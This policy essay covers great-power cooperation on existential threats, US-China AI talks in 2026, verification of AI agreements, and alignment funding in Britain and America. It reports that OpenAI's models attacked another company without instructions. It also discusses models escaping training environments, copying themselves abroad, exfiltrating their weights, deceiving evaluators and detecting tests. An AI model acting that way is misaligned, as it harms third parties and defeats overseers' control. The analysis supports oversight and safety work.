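In *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), Sears examined ten attempts to persuade states that something threatened all of humanity, three of them in detail. The table groups the attempts by subject, and its last column follows a summary by Gideon Futerman, who counts four of the attempts as at least partly successful.

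| Subject | Attempts | Partly successful |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | International control of atomic energy, non-proliferation, nuclear winter, prohibition | Non-proliferation and nuclear winter |
| Climate | Global warming, climate emergency | Neither |
| Biological weapons | One | Yes |
| Ozone hole | One | Yes |
| Biodiversity loss | One | No |
| Artificial intelligence | One | No |

Sears counted an attempt as a failure only if someone with a legitimate claim to speak described an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action to survive it, and states then did too little to reduce or neutralize the threat. According to his abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, "great power consensus or rivalry" is the central dynamic behind success or failure. In the failures, each great power came to see the danger mainly as a matter of its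 own survival, and worried more about falling behind a rival than about the shared threat.

### The bomb and the ozone layer

The attempt to control atomic energy began well. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to work towards eliminating atomic weapons. In March a panel of American advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an international authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. They reasoned that inspectors would struggle to find a secret bomb project among legitimate national plants, but that if no country could own such a plant, finding a nationally owned one would prove cheating.

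Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan in June and told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". He added a rule that no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had the bomb. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and setting up controls afterwards. The United States would then have to give up its bombs before anyone could inspect the Soviet Union, which was building its own. The commission approved the American plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

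Baruch appealed to humanity in language about as universal as a diplomat's can be, but his plan failed because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would accept a period in which only the other was protected.

Protecting the ozone layer is the clearest success. British scientists reported in 1985 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals mainly responsible, by the end of the century. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and later set up a fund to help them. As evidence of the damage grew, they replaced the cut with a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the agreement, and scientists expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover in the 2060s.

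Protecting the ozone layer was also an easy case. No army needed CFCs for an advantage over its enemies, and the largest manufacturers could make substitutes. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that, by the American government's estimates, the United States would have gained more than a trillion dollars in benefits by cutting CFCs on its own, at a cost of about $21 billion. Cutting them served both the national interest and the shared interest. The measures were fairly ordinary, including production limits and trade rules. Governments protected humanity from a global danger largely through environmental regulation, so the case is weak evidence that they need to declare an emergency to do so.

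### Futerman's case against Aschenbrenner

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Futerman used Sears's findings to argue against the proposal that America should build a lead over China and spend part of it on safety. He counted 31 mentions of "national security" in *Situational Awareness* and six of "humanity". He found that only one of its seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to the danger from AI itself, while three described a race with China.

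Futerman's main argument supports the worry that officials would never agree to use up their lead. He thinks that once they believe national survival depends on winning, the belief will outlast the reasons for it. The Manhattan Project began partly from fear of a German bomb and continued after that fear had gone. Scientists who wanted international control afterwards, including Oppenheimer and Leo Szilard, lost to officials who wanted more weapons.

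Futerman also thinks cooperation would be easier than it was in 1946, because nobody has superintelligence yet, so no country would have to give it up. If building it takes a vast state project, governments could agree not to pay for something costly and dangerous. If each side expects the other to attack rather than lose the race, neither can count on winning.

Readers raised some good objections in the discussion that followed. One argued that Futerman had shown that Aschenbrenner neglected an alternative, but not that the alternative would work. Another noted that Aschenbrenner was confident a few extra months would be enough to solve alignment, in which case even a modest lead would be valuable. A third asked what Futerman would do if neither a pause nor a shared framing was politically possible, and thought security officials might persuade Republicans who had come to associate AI safety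 with "wokeness".

Futerman replied that he too was pessimistic about a shared framing under a second Trump administration, but that this didn't make the national framing any safer. His answer is plausible for modest measures, since governments can require testing or protect model weights from theft through normal politics. It is less convincing for an international pause, which would probably need leaders to treat the danger as exceptional.

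### What ten cases can prove

The most serious objection is that the definition of failure assumes part of the conclusion. Futerman wrote that national framings are "definitionally" dangerous if they lead to macrosecuritization failure. But Sears's definition of failure already includes an inadequate response to the threat, so it is true by definition that failure leaves humanity in danger. Evidence is still needed to show whether national framings cause failure. Futerman conceded that he had put this badly and called the definition "quite slippery", since states might act effectively even if the shared framing never caught on. For example, the United States decided in 1969 to abandon biological weapons, mostly for its own security.

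The sample is also effectively smaller than ten. Four of the cases concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate, so the ten cover only six subjects, and the same great powers appear in nearly all of them. Scholars also disagree about the results. Futerman counts non-proliferation as a partial success, but Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt concerning nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded so far. They find existing explanations of these failures disparate and unconvincing, and offer one based on how people think about time, because calling a threat existential implies that humanity's time may run out.

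It is also unclear whether talk of national survival makes governments refuse to cooperate, because hostility between them could cause both. Sears's own emphasis on great power rivalry fits this explanation at least as well as it fits Futerman's emphasis on narratives. If rivalry is the main cause, a better-worded appeal to humanity will achieve little until relations improve. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, likewise puts repairing relations between the great powers at the centre of the remedy for nuclear danger. Lewis-Jones attributes part of the obstacle to ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. A country that thinks of itself as a nuclear power may resist disarming even if disarmament would make it safer.

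Success could also have drawbacks. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask whether a policy built on Sears's ideas would safeguard humanity or globalize power. Someone has to speak for humanity, and an authority able to stop dangerous AI everywhere could also stop many other activities.

AI differs from the earlier cases in ways that make cooperation both easier and harder. A country can control its own atomic bombs, but an AI system that has escaped control is no use to anybody, so rivals have a stronger common interest than they had in 1946. Until it escapes, though, the system may be extremely valuable, and its owner may not know that anything is wrong, whereas scientists could measure the hole in the ozone layer.

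### What governments signed before 2026

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union adopted the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. It was the first major agreement to mention misalignment. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that this harm could come from intentional misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration described the problem more accurately than most national documents of that year.

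The signatories promised to identify shared risks, develop their own policies and keep cooperating. They set no limits and asked for no inspections, so by Sears's standard this was at most the start of an attempt. The consensus was also weak. China attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not join the ministers' statement on severe risks. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final statement, which said little about catastrophic risk, but the United States and Britain refused to.

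Scientists went much further through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together researchers such as Bengio, Russell and Andrew Yao, China's best-known computer scientist. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. In Venice that September they asked states to prepare jointly for emergencies, and in Shanghai in July 2025 they called for red lines that countries could verify. None of the participants could commit a government, but those from China and the United States agreed about loss of control while their governments competed over chips. Their agreement shows that national background doesn't dictate whether people see loss of control as a shared danger.

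### What Chinese documents mean by control

Chinese officials use the language of loss of control more openly than American ones, but their terms can be misread. *Anquan*, the usual word for AI safety, also means security. When Xi Jinping urged party leaders in April 2025 to build "controllable" AI hardware and software, he meant technology that foreign suppliers could not cut off. In the same speech he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response to AI's risks, which is closer to what safety researchers want.

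The most explicit document is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a national standards committee published in September 2025 under the direction of China's internet regulator. A 2024 version listed among its ethical risks the possibility that AI might replicate itself, seek power and try to take control from people. The 2025 version made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. It described loss of control as a threat to human survival and development, and said AI must remain under human control.

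That is a clear case of treating humanity as what needs protection. However, the framework is guidance, and the duties that Chinese law places on chatbot companies mostly concern content, as the government's test questions show. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, directs the state to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI. The same article promotes AI research and computing infrastructure. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025 also deals mostly with development and access, and one of its thirteen points covers safety governance.

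Sceptics can fairly say that calls for global restraint suit a country that is behind. Other governments could still test the documents by making specific proposals, and they would learn something even if the proposals were refused.

### Washington and Shenzhen

Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He then did much of the negotiating on AI risk. He seems to have seen no contradiction, and there need not be one, since rivals have often agreed on ways to avoid accidents.

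The visit produced US and Chinese commitments to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents. Both commitments appear in the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and in Xinhua's list, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House also said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

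The dialogue resembles the narrow one that Beall proposed to Congress in 2025, although he wanted it for when uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that count as national security threats, which might exclude a model that escaped but did little damage. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

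On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted.

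Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and records no reply to this from Trump. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports Trump's warning that regulation could hold back innovation. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that the two leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it.

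The next day Bessent was more specific, saying on American television that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him applying the promise first to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and finally to the launch of a "major military operation", all in one interview. A drone that picks its own targets in a battle already under way would break the first version but might comply with the third. More than a week later, neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

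| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Written, in the White House fact sheet | Written, in Xinhua's September list |
| A channel for AI incidents | Written, in the same fact sheet | Written, in the same list |
| Sharing methods for testing models | Bessent's expectation, in a speech | Absent from the September list |
| AI always under human control | Bessent's hope for "human judgment", in a speech | Xi's remark, in Xinhua's November article |
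| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's account, on television | Absent from the November article |

Only the first two rows are commitments that both governments published. Two years earlier, they had made a narrower but firmer statement. After Joe Biden met Xi in Lima in November 2024, both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

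### A human in the decision

A promise to keep people in military decisions would prevent a faulty or misaligned system from starting an attack by itself. That is worth having, especially for nuclear weapons, but the promise would do little else about misalignment.

An officer who approves every strike still depends on what the software reports. A targeting model that left out evidence likely to make the officer hesitate would still satisfy Bessent's promise, because a person would make each decision. The promise is also limited to armed forces. No military decision was involved when OpenAI's models attacked another company in July 2026, and none would be involved if a commercial model copied itself to servers abroad.

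Xi's statement in Shenzhen about control covers AI in general and could include loss of control, but it is too vague to act on. Bessent's is more specific but covers only a small part of the problem. A negotiator could combine the two by asking each country to show that its developers can shut down their most capable models and have tested whether those models try to prevent shutdown.

### What an agreement would have to verify

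The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Sears counts as a partial success, had no inspection system. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Countries that signed an AI agreement would face a similar temptation to cheat. What inspectors would need depends on what those countries promise.

A limit on training is the easiest promise to check, because training a large model requires many specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second. Then 10,000 chips would need about nine and a half months to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in Biden's order, and 100,000 would need about a month. Inspectors could look for buildings that use large amounts of power and keep a register of who owns the chips.

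They would also need to know what the chips are being used for. In a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights during training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips and check the snapshots against the developer's record of the run. If a forbidden project used 1% of a country's registered chips, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. If the project used 0.1%, inspectors would need to sample about 3,000 for the same chance. Neither sample would catch a project that ran on smuggled, unregistered chips, and better algorithms would gradually allow dangerous training runs to fit below any fixed limit on computing power.

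Countries that set up an incident channel need to agree on which incidents to report. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a treaty that requires a country to report a nuclear accident if radioactive material may cross its border and affect another state's safety. The United States and China could start from the definition of a "control incident" in October's American guidance, which covers significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take. They would also need a deadline, named officials on each side, and some assurance that neither would use a warning as evidence for sanctions. Concealment would be harder to detect than in 1986, because Swedish instruments picked up the radiation before Moscow announced the accident, whereas an escaped model might leave no trace abroad until it attacked something.

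Human control over weapons is harder to verify, since an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for human permission. The two countries could keep tamper-resistant records of each authorization and share some of them after a disputed incident, but armed forces would be reluctant to show a rival how they make decisions.

Alignment is the hardest thing to verify. Inspectors could confirm that a developer had run an agreed set of tests, perhaps with software that hides the model's weights from them, but not that a model which passed would behave the same way afterwards. An agreement that depended on proof of alignment would be unenforceable at present, so negotiators would have to limit training, access or deployment instead. The commitments of September 2026 include no such limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

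## Does a security framing help or distort technical work?

Governments have begun to fund research that could one day let inspectors verify alignment, and often present it as a contribution to security. This label may attract money that alignment research would not otherwise have received, or it may steer researchers towards whatever worries security officials most.

### A test for distortion

A framing distorts research when it changes a problem's priority for reasons unrelated to how much harm the problem could do, how likely research is to help, or how many people already work on it. Suppose an official can fund only one project, either to detect hidden behaviour that a foreign agent planted in a model or to detect hidden behaviour that arose in training without anyone planting it. It would be reasonable for her to choose the first because researchers have better tools for finding planted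 behaviour, but the framing would have distorted her decision if she chose it because there was a foreign culprit.

The test also has to consider what would have been spent without the security interest, which might be nothing. Suppose a government would have spent £10 million on AI research, half of it on alignment, but security officials persuade it to spend £200 million, a tenth of it on alignment. Alignment's share falls from 50% to 10%, but its budget grows from £5 million to £20 million. The £200 million might be far better spent in other ways, but this is still a gain unless the other £180 million is used to hire people who would otherwise have done the alignment work.

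### Britain's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, in July 2025, five months after it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. The fund began with just over £15 million and had £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with an average grant of roughly £450,000.

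The security label seems to have had little effect on which projects won. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, the institute asks how to stop AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security", even when they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Apart from the quoted phrase, these are the standard questions of the field. The institute describes three of the winning projects:

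- **LawZero**, Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, so that it has less reason to deceive anyone.
- **Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris**, economists at Yale and MIT, are studying how rules and incentives could shape an AI system's behaviour, including what the system remembers and what it deliberately forgets.
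- **Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli** at Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution. Developers could then better predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach.

None of the three involves a foreign enemy, and a defence committee would probably struggle to see the point of the Stanford project. AISI has also funded alignment generously compared with other subjects. Alignment awards can reach £1 million, while the limit is £200,000 for the Challenge Fund, whose subjects include cyberattacks and misuse (the UK AI Security Institute's *Grants*). An earlier scheme to protect infrastructure and public systems gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each (the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*), so it cost £4 million at most.

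Not all of the Alignment Project's £27 million (about $36 million) is new money, because its backers include companies and charities that might have supported similar work themselves. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.) The Alignment Project is three times that size, but Open Philanthropy was already planning to spend much more in 2025. A government institute still brought in Canadian and Australian public bodies, computing power and expert reviewers, which a private foundation would have found harder to assemble.

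Ministers also gave an economic justification. "Trust is one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption," said Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In the same announcement, the government promised a second round of grants that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute was telling applicants on its *The Alignment Project* page that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave no reason. It would be distortion if managers shelved the round because cyberattacks were more prominent in the news, but not if they had too few staff to supervise another 60 projects.

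### Alignment, biology and cyber defence

Britain's October 2026 budget allows a rough comparison of spending on different dangers. The table lists the Alignment Project's funding alongside the sums in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

| Subject | Money announced | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Over £27 million, partly from companies, charities and other countries | Research grants awarded in the first round |
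| Biological threats | £165 million, plus up to £200 million in company credits and support | A new AI Biosecurity Lab, disease surveillance, vaccines and treatments |
| Cyberattacks | £130 million | AI tools for cyber defence, and a centre to find weaknesses in infrastructure |
| No published split | £120 million | More testing and research at AISI |

Biology and cyber defence together received £295 million of public money, about 11 times the size of the Alignment Project. If AISI spent all of its extra £120 million on alignment, the ratio would still be two to one. The table leaves out the AI companies' own alignment teams and Safeguarded AI, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's teams, which include experts in formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that software behaves as specified. Their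 work could help against accidents and attacks as well as misalignment, so it does not fit in a single row of the table.

A ratio of 11 to one does not by itself show distortion. Disease surveillance and vaccines would also be useful in a natural outbreak, and laboratory work costs more than mathematical research. Much of the money pays for using AI to defend against dangers that predate it, and very little goes to research on AI misuse in the narrow sense. Officials can also cite years of work on vaccines as evidence that they know how to use money to protect people, which nobody can yet say about alignment.

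The institute turned down about 40 shortlisted alignment projects. Funding all of them at the average grant would have cost roughly £18 million, or 6% of the sum for biology and cyber defence. Some of the 40 probably deserved rejection, but all had passed a first round that eliminated seven out of eight applicants, so a lack of promising ideas was probably not the main limit on alignment spending.

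The companies' contributions are even more lopsided. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reports that OpenAI will give the lab £100 million in computing and model credits, almost 18 times its contribution to the Alignment Project. Credits cost a company less to provide than their face value, so the real difference is smaller.

The UK's funding for AI risks gives one good reason to suspect distortion. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the funding to growing concern over security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. In the OpenAI case, models had attacked another company without instructions. The government's response included £130 million to defend potential victims, which makes sense because a company needs much the same defences against a rogue model as against a criminal. But the government announced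 no specific sum for finding out why a model would attack anyone. The named sums went mostly to subjects backed by established agencies, such as the health security agency and the defence laboratory that will work with the new biosecurity lab.

### What the American plan has paid for

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a section on interpretability, control and robustness. In a passage quoted by Breaking Defense, the plan argued that technologists often cannot explain why a language model gave a particular answer, which makes such models hard to use "where lives are at stake". It proposed a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, and hackathons in which outside experts would examine AI systems.

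DARPA runs the programme, called AI Forge, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university research. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published in June, sets out 15 research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and resistance to attack. The challenges came out of a workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies.

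Misalignment is far more prominent here than in the 2016 research plan, which gave it two sentences. DARPA asks for ways to contain an agent whose "learned goals diverge from operator intent", to probe models for deception, and to build tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. It also says these problems remain underfunded because companies have little commercial reason to work on them, and such neglect is a legitimate reason to give a problem higher priority.

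DARPA's definition of goal misgeneralization is slightly off. It describes a learned capability that works in training and "fails catastrophically" in a new situation. Alignment researchers usually mean that the system remains capable but pursues the wrong goal. In a 2022 experiment, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran skilfully to the far right. A programme officer using DARPA's definition might look for systems that stop working and overlook one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

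The clearest distortion is in a DARPA challenge on continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after the military deploys it. DARPA "takes the position" that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to stop enemies from poisoning the data. But a system that keeps learning can also change after it has passed its tests, even if no enemy interferes. DARPA answered the research question of whether to field such a system in advance, because commanders want machines that adapt quickly.

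DARPA first expected AI Forge projects to cost between $750,000 and $3 million or more. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, on the programme's official platform, gives a limit of $1.5 million for each one-year project in the first cycle. Eight projects at that limit would cost as much as Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment in 2024. In August 2026, 13 months after the Action Plan, the platform listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects. According to GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, DARPA has since set a second agenda, which adds a challenge on keeping control of AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves.

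These figures aren't enough to make an American version of the British table. DARPA has given the size of individual projects but not a total for the programme, and many agencies pay for defence against cyberattacks and biological weapons without listing AI-related spending separately. Some defence research also falls between the categories. DARPA's CLARA programme, described in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, combines machine learning with rule-based reasoning for jobs such as planning and supply chains. It addresses JASON's concern with reliability and could make systems easier to check, but it is hard to call it alignment research.

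American alignment research has not always needed a defence justification. In 2023 the NSF, a civilian agency, gave about $11 million to research on safe AI systems in a partnership with Open Philanthropy. In 2025 it cancelled more than a thousand grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. Party politics explains those cuts better than national security does, and it is unclear how much alignment research they affected. The NSF has since combined AI with cybersecurity in a scholarship programme, announcing the first awards in 2026, and much of its most visible work on controlling AI now takes place through a national security programme.

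### Who is allowed to do the work

A security framing can distort research by changing who does it as well as what it is about. Only American citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead an AI Forge project. Other foreign nationals may take part with approval, which they need before the team presents its proposal. Only universities and military academies may apply, so an alignment nonprofit would have to join as a partner. Each university may submit only one proposal per cycle, however many strong alignment groups it has.

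Most of these rules have little to do with the quality of the research. The citizenship rule protects against spies, but the projects are unclassified and DARPA wants their results released as open-source software, so there is less to protect than in a weapons programme. The limit of one proposal per university is probably meant to keep down the number of applications. Britain's Alignment Project, also run by a security institute, funded researchers in eight countries, so security programmes do not have to exclude foreign project leaders as DARPA chose to.

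The open-source requirement deserves some credit because anybody, including a researcher who could not lead a project, will be able to use the resulting tools. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a call for responses, appeared on LessWrong, which suggests that somebody wanted alignment researchers to apply.

### If the government built AGI itself

The most extreme security framing would put the government in charge of building AGI, as the U.S.-China commission proposed in 2024. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose ways of making such a project less dangerous, but takes no position on whether it would be wise.

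Central control would make some problems easier to solve. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights. A single project could also ignore competition between American companies. Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A government project could instead set one list of results that would trigger a pause. A project with no customers would also be under less pressure to release a model early. It might still use the model internally to speed up its research, and Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a catastrophe could begin during internal use or even during training.

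A government could also write stricter reporting rules. In 2025 OpenAI promised to run its safety tests each time effective compute doubled, Anthropic each time it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind each time it grew sixfold. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If it grew a hundredfold, OpenAI would run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three, and Google DeepMind two. A central project could adopt OpenAI's rule, the strictest, without falling behind a domestic competitor.

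Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed emergency procedure, a junior engineer who sees a model trying to break out of its training environment tells a designated senior colleague, who stops the run. That colleague has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within about an hour, the engineer justifies the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams, and a credible threat goes to the board within several more hours. Before training resumes, the technical team must present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board must accept it. Toyota uses a similar principle in its factories, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line.

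None of this makes alignment easier to solve. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will write a convincing safety case for very advanced models before the project is ready to train them, and concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. But the government would probably have started the project to beat China, and the project's leaders might accept inconclusive test results for fear of falling behind. Nathan Sears's cases suggest that great powers often make that choice. Ending competition between American companies could strengthen the incentive to continue, since officials who had staked the country's security on one project would find it very hard to stop.

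Outside review would suffer most under a secret project. Universities, nonprofits and competing companies can now test released models and publish embarrassing results. A secret project would have to recreate that scrutiny internally, with a board, auditors and a separate team to estimate the risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests recruiting from independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research, but this would leave fewer reviewers outside the project. People who understand both AI and auditing are also rare, and the project would already have absorbed many of the companies' staff.

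Dissent would be harder too. The legal protection for officials who use government dissent channels is "untested". The law protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", which is hard to show when experts disagree about whether the danger exists. Hastings-Woodhouse would change the standard to a reasonable belief that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. If any employee could stop a training run, a saboteur could too, so halts of more than about an hour would need senior approval.

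The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. Four physicists advised its Interim Committee, but they were not full members and their advice was not binding. Other scientists on the project petitioned unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japan. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants Congress to give the board binding power over training and internal use, and wants technical experts to be full members. The commission's 2024 proposal included nothing of the kind. A central project with such a board might well be safer than several companies racing each other, but a government in a hurry has little reason to create a board that can stop it.

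### Which research gains and which may lose

| Research area | Likely effect of a security framing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Information security | Large gain | Governments already know how to guard secrets |
| Containing AI agents | Gain | It resembles protection against a disloyal employee |
| Finding planted backdoors | Gain | There is a foreign suspect |
| Interpretability | Gain | Commanders want to know why a system failed |
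| Checking compliance with treaties | Gain, if officials want a treaty | National laboratories have done it for nuclear weapons |
| How goals form during training | Uncertain | It may take many years to produce a usable tool |
| What a model should refuse to do | Possible loss | Military buyers want obedience to the operator |
| Work with foreign researchers | Loss in the United States | Citizenship rules and clearances |

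Information security is the best example of work that serves both purposes. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and its data centre limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, copying out the weights would take more than 11 days, whether the thief was a Chinese spy or the model itself. Security staff would have that long to notice. Security also protects alignment work, because a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its model cannot fix or withdraw a stolen copy.

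Research on refusal is in a weaker position. DARPA defines AI control as making systems "reliably execute human intent", by which it nearly always means the operator's intent. Such control offers no protection against the misuse of aligned systems, which was Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's concern. A defence agency will find it awkward to fund research on when a model should disobey soldiers, particularly after the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic.

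The best argument for a security framing is that it brought alignment research into an administration that disliked the word "safety". A month before the Action Plan, Lutnick had removed loss of control from CAISI's list of dangers. The administration then asked DARPA to study control, and DARPA's list now includes deceptive agents and misaligned goals. Trump's officials would be very unlikely to approve the same work as a precaution against human extinction. Researchers also need large computers and access to the best models. Few universities can afford these, but AI Forge is meant to provide them.

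The best case against a security framing is that it could leave less time for alignment research. Suppose alignment needs 1,000 researcher-years of work and 200 people are working on it. They would finish in five years, a year before dangerous systems arrive. If security funding raises their number to 300, they would finish in three years and four months. But if the same framing starts a race that brings dangerous systems after only three years, the larger group would finish four months too late. The lost time wouldn't appear in any budget, and it could outweigh every grant mentioned above. Real research can't be divided so evenly among people, but the example shows why a bigger alignment budget doesn't prove that the framing helped.

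People who think that companies and China would have raced anyway can reasonably see the extra researchers as pure gain, while those who think that talk of national survival drives the race will say the grants do too little to make up for it. The funding record supports the narrower conclusion that a government can fund alignment research as a security matter without promising to beat anyone. AISI did so with Canadian and Australian partners, and its research questions name no rival country. In the United States, the same research comes with a promise of "American AI dominance" in the introduction to DARPA's list of challenges.
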